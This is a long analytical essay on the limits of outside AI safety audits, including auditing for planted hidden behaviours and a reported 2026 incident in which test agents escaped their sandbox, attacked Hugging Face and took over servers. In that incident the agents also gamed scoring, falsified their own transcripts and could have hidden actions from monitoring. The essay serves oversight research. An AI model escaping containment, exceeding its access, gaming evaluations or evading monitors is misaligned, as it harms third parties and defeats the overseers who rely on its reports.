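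Some promising methods depend on what the developer shares. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama on the answers that 14 AuditBench models gave to ordinary chat prompts. The copies picked up the hidden behaviours but were worse at concealing them. Under the most direct questioning, the original models confessed 22% of the time on average, and the copies 65%, measured at the point in training when each copy confessed most often. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers used a smaller Llama that had not started from the same weights. An outside auditor of a closed model would therefore need an earlier version of that model, which only the developer has.

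### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Engineers who test crack detection grow fatigue cracks in their specimens, because a saw cut might be easier or harder to find than a real crack. AI researchers have less reason to think their planted flaws resemble real ones. They usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas an unwanted behaviour in a commercial model would probably develop during months of varied training.

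Narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 altered models with their originals. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the extra training even when the models were processing unrelated text. An agent with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the effect in these tests.

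Planting a behaviour more realistically often makes it harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven different methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41% of the time on average, but only 11% when the researchers had worked the examples into the model's original training. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, unlike in the earlier study. The models had only about a billion weights, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Still, the results suggest that tests on narrowly trained models overstate how well white-box tools would work in a real audit.

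Tests with planted behaviours can also underestimate what auditors can find, because planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some had become so limited that they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained 80 such models by a gentler method. One white-box tool, which reads likely next words from a model's middle layers, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. An auditor might therefore find some behaviours more easily in an undamaged commercial model than in a damaged test model.

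Concealment is probably the least realistic feature of models with planted behaviour. Researchers train these models directly not to confess, which may make them conceal their behaviour more than a model that acquired an unwanted behaviour by accident. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing planted-behaviour model reliably evades audits by strategy, as a capable model with its own aims might, so current success rates can't show how well auditors would do against such a model.

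Researchers can avoid planting behaviours by studying ones that arose in ordinary training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied a version of Alibaba's Qwen that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. They fine-tuned the model on examples of this behaviour while letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. When 5% of these parameters could change, the model reached 64% of its score with all of them trainable. For two behaviours it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Auditors need fine-tuning access and a good guess at the behaviour to use this method, and the researchers haven't tried it in a realistic audit.

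Researchers can test auditors on a natural behaviour only after somebody has discovered it, so these tests leave out behaviours that every auditor has missed so far. They could partly correct for this by giving auditors older models whose flaws were discovered only after release, without telling them what the flaws are.

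## What the terms of an AI evaluation leave out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This gave outside investigators a rare chance to study a serious failure that nobody had planted. OpenAI let them read the agents' raw chains of thought, but it fixed the dates they could study and limited the questions they could answer.

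### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed, as well as how OpenAI had protected its systems and how it had responded.

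| | Within the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Message boards that agents used in training from May; attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Behaviour | The agents' actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment during the attack | Whether this was part of a wider pattern; whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances |
| Causes | The agents' instructions and the nature of the test | How training had produced the behaviour |
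| OpenAI | Which models took part and what it used them for | Its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its own investigation and its planned remedies |

OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to an internal server that supplied agents with software, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the agents' transcripts support the second date. The investigators couldn't check the first because that was also out of scope. In practice, nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, so some press accounts describe the investigation as covering a single week.

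The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

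According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently said that a full investigation would need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. METR expected this to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind.

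OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main research model, which bears directly on the first of the seven questions. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That statement is more useful than silence about redactions, but readers cannot verify it.

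### What the investigators found

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding one another they could produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They assumed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

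According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and less to steal solutions. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped, so the general finding seems more reliable than the figures.

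Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, though agents often wrote that it was outside their task and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigators also found that at least 96 agents, about 7% of those studied, had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a serious problem for an investigation that relies on transcripts as its main evidence.

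### How fuller data changed the report

OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and on 3 August they asked for broader data. OpenAI said collecting it would take substantial time, and chose to continue with the existing transcripts as long as the report described their limits.

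During the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They picked 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three, though a later search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Afterward, it used a simpler, more inclusive search to collect about 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

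On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and identified the likely source of six more. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages that came from agents in the dataset could still be as low as about 95%, at 95% confidence. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity.

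Auditors can rarely measure their own coverage this well. They could here because the board gave them a separate record of what the agents had written. But the measurement applies only to that board and those dates, so even complete data on one week of July would show nothing about what agents did in May.

The extra data changed the findings and made them more certain. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified transcripts, which the investigators discovered only on the third visit. They had also mistaken the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work, which appeared throughout the messages, for the name of a project stage. Cotra said their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were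 kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back twice. But if it had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and the investigators had no right to insist on more.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators couldn't determine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern, because both questions were out of scope. The end date of 13 July also weakened the evidence within the scope, because the investigators had no later transcripts to check whether agents had altered old messages on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control over its systems to make such changes fairly easy. The investigators thought this was unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and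 every attempt they saw had failed.

The short visits also forced the investigators to rely on AI for most of the analysis, which they gave to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million, three people reading full-time would need more than ten years to finish them.

These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous". METR saw no sign that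 the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

With more time, the investigators could have checked more of this work by hand, though no realistic extension would have let them read everything. A second model from another developer might have caught some errors, since it would be less likely to share the first model's biases.

### Whether the scope was too narrow

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, was one of the sharpest critics, even though his chief scientist had been one of the investigators. He said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

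Heidy Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She told reporters that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though companies in those industries also care about their intellectual property. The comparison with AI is fair, but reviewers in those industries can have narrow scopes as well. Oak Ridge's review of the Belgian reactor vessels, for example, left out the ultrasonic inspections. The regulator chose that limit, whereas OpenAI chose the limits on an investigation of itself.

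The investigators defend the arrangement as a good precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions openly and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR also says it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this concern, and its need for good working relationships with companies, affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

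This defence gives readers good reason to trust most of the answers to the seven questions. But it doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection, because generous access to one week's transcripts can't make up for excluding the events he considers more important. The admission about drafting is also a reason for some caution. Authors who need to be invited back may write a gentler report than they otherwise would, even if every conclusion in it is accurate.

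### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report covers the whole period from May to July, including the events that the outside investigators could not examine. The table uses OpenAI's dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and around this time an internal team notices message-board activity |
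| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the activity, but they advise that stopping the test isn't necessary |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the server down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and another alert begins the main response |
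| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI could have acted earlier on several occasions, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July both fell within the period the investigators examined, but the questions set for them excluded how OpenAI handled either event. Extending the dates alone would therefore not have let outsiders examine those decisions.

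OpenAI was more open about its failures than the terms it gave METR might suggest, but the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account of them. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it had hired these advisers to assist its lawyers.

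OpenAI's report is also less detailed than METR's 91-page report, and less than half as long. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and included no code, unlike Hugging Face in its own account of the attack. OpenAI also emphasises the agents' search for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR found that they focused more on deceiving the scoring system. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has the answer from disguising how it got it.

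### Tests before a model's release

Outside evaluators more often test a model shortly before its release, when they may have only days. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought, the final version of the model, and a second version it called "railfree", which apparently lacked the usual guardrails. METR's staff worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for their post.

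METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400).

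METR declined to treat any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on test scores OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. That conclusion seems reasonable, though it is less independent than one based on METR's own results.

METR focused more on what the model could do than on its aims. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect something worse. METR published this view on 26 June, the day agents took control of OpenAI's internal server. Agents had been using message boards since May, but OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of this. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

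An evaluator who learns about incidents from a developer can assess only those the developer has noticed and chosen to share. METR warned at the time that future models might become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out because doing so would take deep access to internal systems. It also told readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

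Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes Anthropic's explanation that the experiments Apollo needed would have taken significant time to develop. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the release, attributes the difficulty to how readily the model recognised tests, and objects that Anthropic mentioned the outcome only as a procedural detail. Apollo was right not to issue a clean result it couldn't support, but readers can't tell from a missing assessment whether the model is safe, and they can overlook it much more easily than a bad one.

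The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed instances (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). One of the models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so strictly its result applies to that snapshot and not to the version customers received. The finding also covers only one kind of work, and the word "confirmed" leaves room for behaviour that the researchers couldn't classify.

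### Time, money and permitted questions

The EU's code of practice for AI developers and AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, both set a minimum of 20 working days for testing a substantially new system. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five working days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

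The amount of computing power an evaluator can use also limits what a test can find. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails with a small budget may succeed with many more attempts. A determined attacker could therefore discover abilities that a brief test missed, even if the evaluator had the right version of the model and asked the right questions.

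Sometimes a developer asks for a review of its methods rather than its model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, OpenAI ran experiments to see whether someone could make it dangerous through further training. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology and made 17 recommendations. It describes the scope as "intentionally narrow", because OpenAI provided guidelines on which recommendations would count. Such a review can improve the developer's experiments a good deal, but people could easily mistake it for an independent finding that the model is safe.

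Publication rules determine how much of this readers can learn. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions did not affect the conclusions. Such a list does the developer almost no harm, because it describes the kinds of information removed without revealing the information itself.

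### Deeper access with less publication

METR and Redwood had even deeper access in a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

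The public learned much less from this pilot than from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Developers have good reason to keep the details of a weakness secret until they fix it, but less reason afterward. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, and they had assessed the system only as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

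In November 2026 OpenAI announced further assessments by the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves. Four months is a large improvement on six days, and it would be premature to dismiss results that no one has seen.

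METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows what a broader set of questions can add. METR did not need the companies' approval of the text and was not limited to one incident. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. These cases are evidence of the kind of wider pattern that the Hugging Face investigators were not allowed to look for.

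The Frontier Risk Report covered only February to March 2026, so it could not include the notes that OpenAI's agents started leaving one another in May. A count of 44 incidents also doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because it includes only the incidents that somebody noticed.

### New York City's hiring audits

A company may still control the scope of an audit that the law requires. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test their hiring tools for bias every year and to publish the results. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer makes the initial decision about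 whether its use meets this test. If it concludes that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, it can skip the audit, and outsiders usually can't see how recruiters use the score.

The rules also fix what the auditor measures. The main figure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but they don't have to calculate it by age or disability. A complete audit could therefore show no sign that a tool rejected nearly every older applicant. The law also doesn't set a minimum impact ratio.

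For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of such tools. Some of the other employers may not use these tools, and others may have decided that their tools aren't covered, so the low numbers don't prove that they broke the law. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

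The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

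## Who could set the scope instead

New York's law requires employers to hire independent auditors, but an employer can still decide that its tool needs no audit. For someone other than the developer to set the scope, that party would have to choose the auditor, decide what to examine, secure access or control the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals that range from private certifiers to government approval before release, and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Most arrangements adopted so far transfer one or two of these four powers and leave the rest with the developer.

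### When a company withholds evidence

Financial auditors face a similar problem, since the company they audit usually pays them and holds the records. Their profession has responded by creating consequences for companies that withhold evidence.

International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what auditors must do when they can't get enough evidence. If the missing evidence could hide an important error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for any effects the missing evidence might have. If it could hide errors that undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give any opinion. Either way, the auditor has to explain why.

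Suppose a retailer won't let its auditor count the stock in one overseas warehouse, which holds 6% of the retailer's assets. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If the retailer also withheld its bank statements and most of its sales records, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

When managers impose such a limit during an audit, the auditor must ask them to remove it, tell the board if they refuse, and look for other evidence. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should resign where this is practical and legal. Under a companion standard, ISA 210, auditors must decline a job if they expect its limits to force a disclaimer of opinion, unless the law requires them to accept.

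This works partly because accounts have a fixed boundary. A company must report on its whole business, so an uncounted warehouse is an obvious gap. Nobody has defined what a full AI safety audit covers. An evaluator who agrees to test one model for a week, and gets that week, has no missing evidence to report, even if the test covers very little. An AI version of the rule would need a standard list of what a full audit includes, so that auditors could report departures from it.

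The rule also works because investors and lenders expect audited accounts, so a disclaimer hurts the company. An AI developer can usually release its model without an outside opinion. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research.

### Audit cards

A less demanding remedy is for auditors to state their limits in a standard form. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that AI evaluation results come with a summary of who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Most of the evaluation reports the paper reviewed left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access to the model.

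A card would let readers distinguish a week of black-box tests from a month of access to the model's weights, but it would not give the auditor any more access. It also depends on the developer's permission to disclose the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this permission "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Even with permission, auditors can list only the exclusions they know about, so they couldn't report being kept out of a second test environment that the company never mentioned.

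### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
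| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The AAL scale would discourage a company from presenting a narrow test as a thorough audit. It wouldn't by itself make any company accept an audit at a higher level, and most of the evidence in an AAL-1 audit would still come from the developer.

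Under the proposals that accompany the scale, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would examine the company's hardware and governance as well as its models, including those it uses only internally. They would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would stop people from applying old results to new versions.

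Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Even a limited right to adjust the scope could be valuable. Suppose a developer leaves 20 internal systems out of an audit, two of which have a serious flaw. An auditor who could pick five of the 20 at random would have a 45% chance of including at least one flawed system, compared with zero under the developer's scope. The developer also couldn't know in advance which systems to tidy up.

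### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in response. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

| Organisation | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
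| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | A six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give the assessors what they need for each task, which can include source code, training data and versions of a model from partway through training. This is far more access than most earlier evaluators received, but it covers only questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo, for instance, can investigate only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

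The limits on talking to staff are probably more serious. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

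Von Arx's objection is strong because an evaluator with excellent access to the agreed evidence may still not know what else to ask for. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood learned how much they were missing only because they could check their evidence against a second record, the agents' message board. An employee who mentions an odd incident over lunch can also reveal missing evidence, and the company is unlikely to have put every such employee on its list.

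Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let Apollo tell readers about the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This is close to a qualified opinion in financial auditing.

Some critics think evaluators shouldn't work inside companies at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".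 Fixed terms and rotating teams would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The model may also treat an insider differently. Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. When told the person worked at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. An embedded evaluator should therefore also test the model while posing as ordinary customers.

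### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

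Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. However, a contract that Reuters saw would bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That could amount to a veto if the company defines "confidential" broadly.

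The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an exclusivity rule would limit each evaluation organisation to one company at a time when there are already few such organisations. A cooling-off period between companies would be less intrusive than having an employee watch, though it would also keep scarce evaluators out of work.

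Redactions are hardest to judge when a trade secret is also evidence of a failure. For example, a new training method might be commercially valuable and also be the reason a model learned to deceive. Apollo's agreement and Amodei both rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can't check why a company redacted something. An independent person with access to the full report could decide disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, so that someone besides the company's managers can see what the public version leaves out.

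### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to help them. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

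Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

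OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what their letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it doesn't fire people for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

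Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding details, and a company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about who may share what. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid all such conversations. The three researchers said this was already happening.

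Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That didn't happen. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI announced in November, although its assessment was narrower than it had proposed. A written list of what employees may tell an assessor, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help both sides, but it would be less useful for the unexpected disclosures that Von Arx considers important.

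### The White House accord and government review

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of oversight the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

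The accord is voluntary and leaves most of the scope to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The outside auditor judges whether the company's controls work as intended, which could leave out hazards the company has no controls for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord does leave these terms undefined, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

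The board committee is a useful addition because it lets an auditor take a disagreement with managers to someone above them. But it would have little effect if the directors saw only reports whose scope the managers had already narrowed. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord mentions that its steps might later become law.

A government agency could choose its own tests. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June 2026 establishing a framework for federal reviews of the most advanced AI systems' national security risks, lasting up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework because the public couldn't see how the reviews would work. Some tests may need to stay classified, but publishing the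 general scope would let outsiders see which risks the reviews omit.

### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale ("systemic") risks, it asks companies to give evaluators adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought. Evaluators should also receive versions of the model with few safeguards, its standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.

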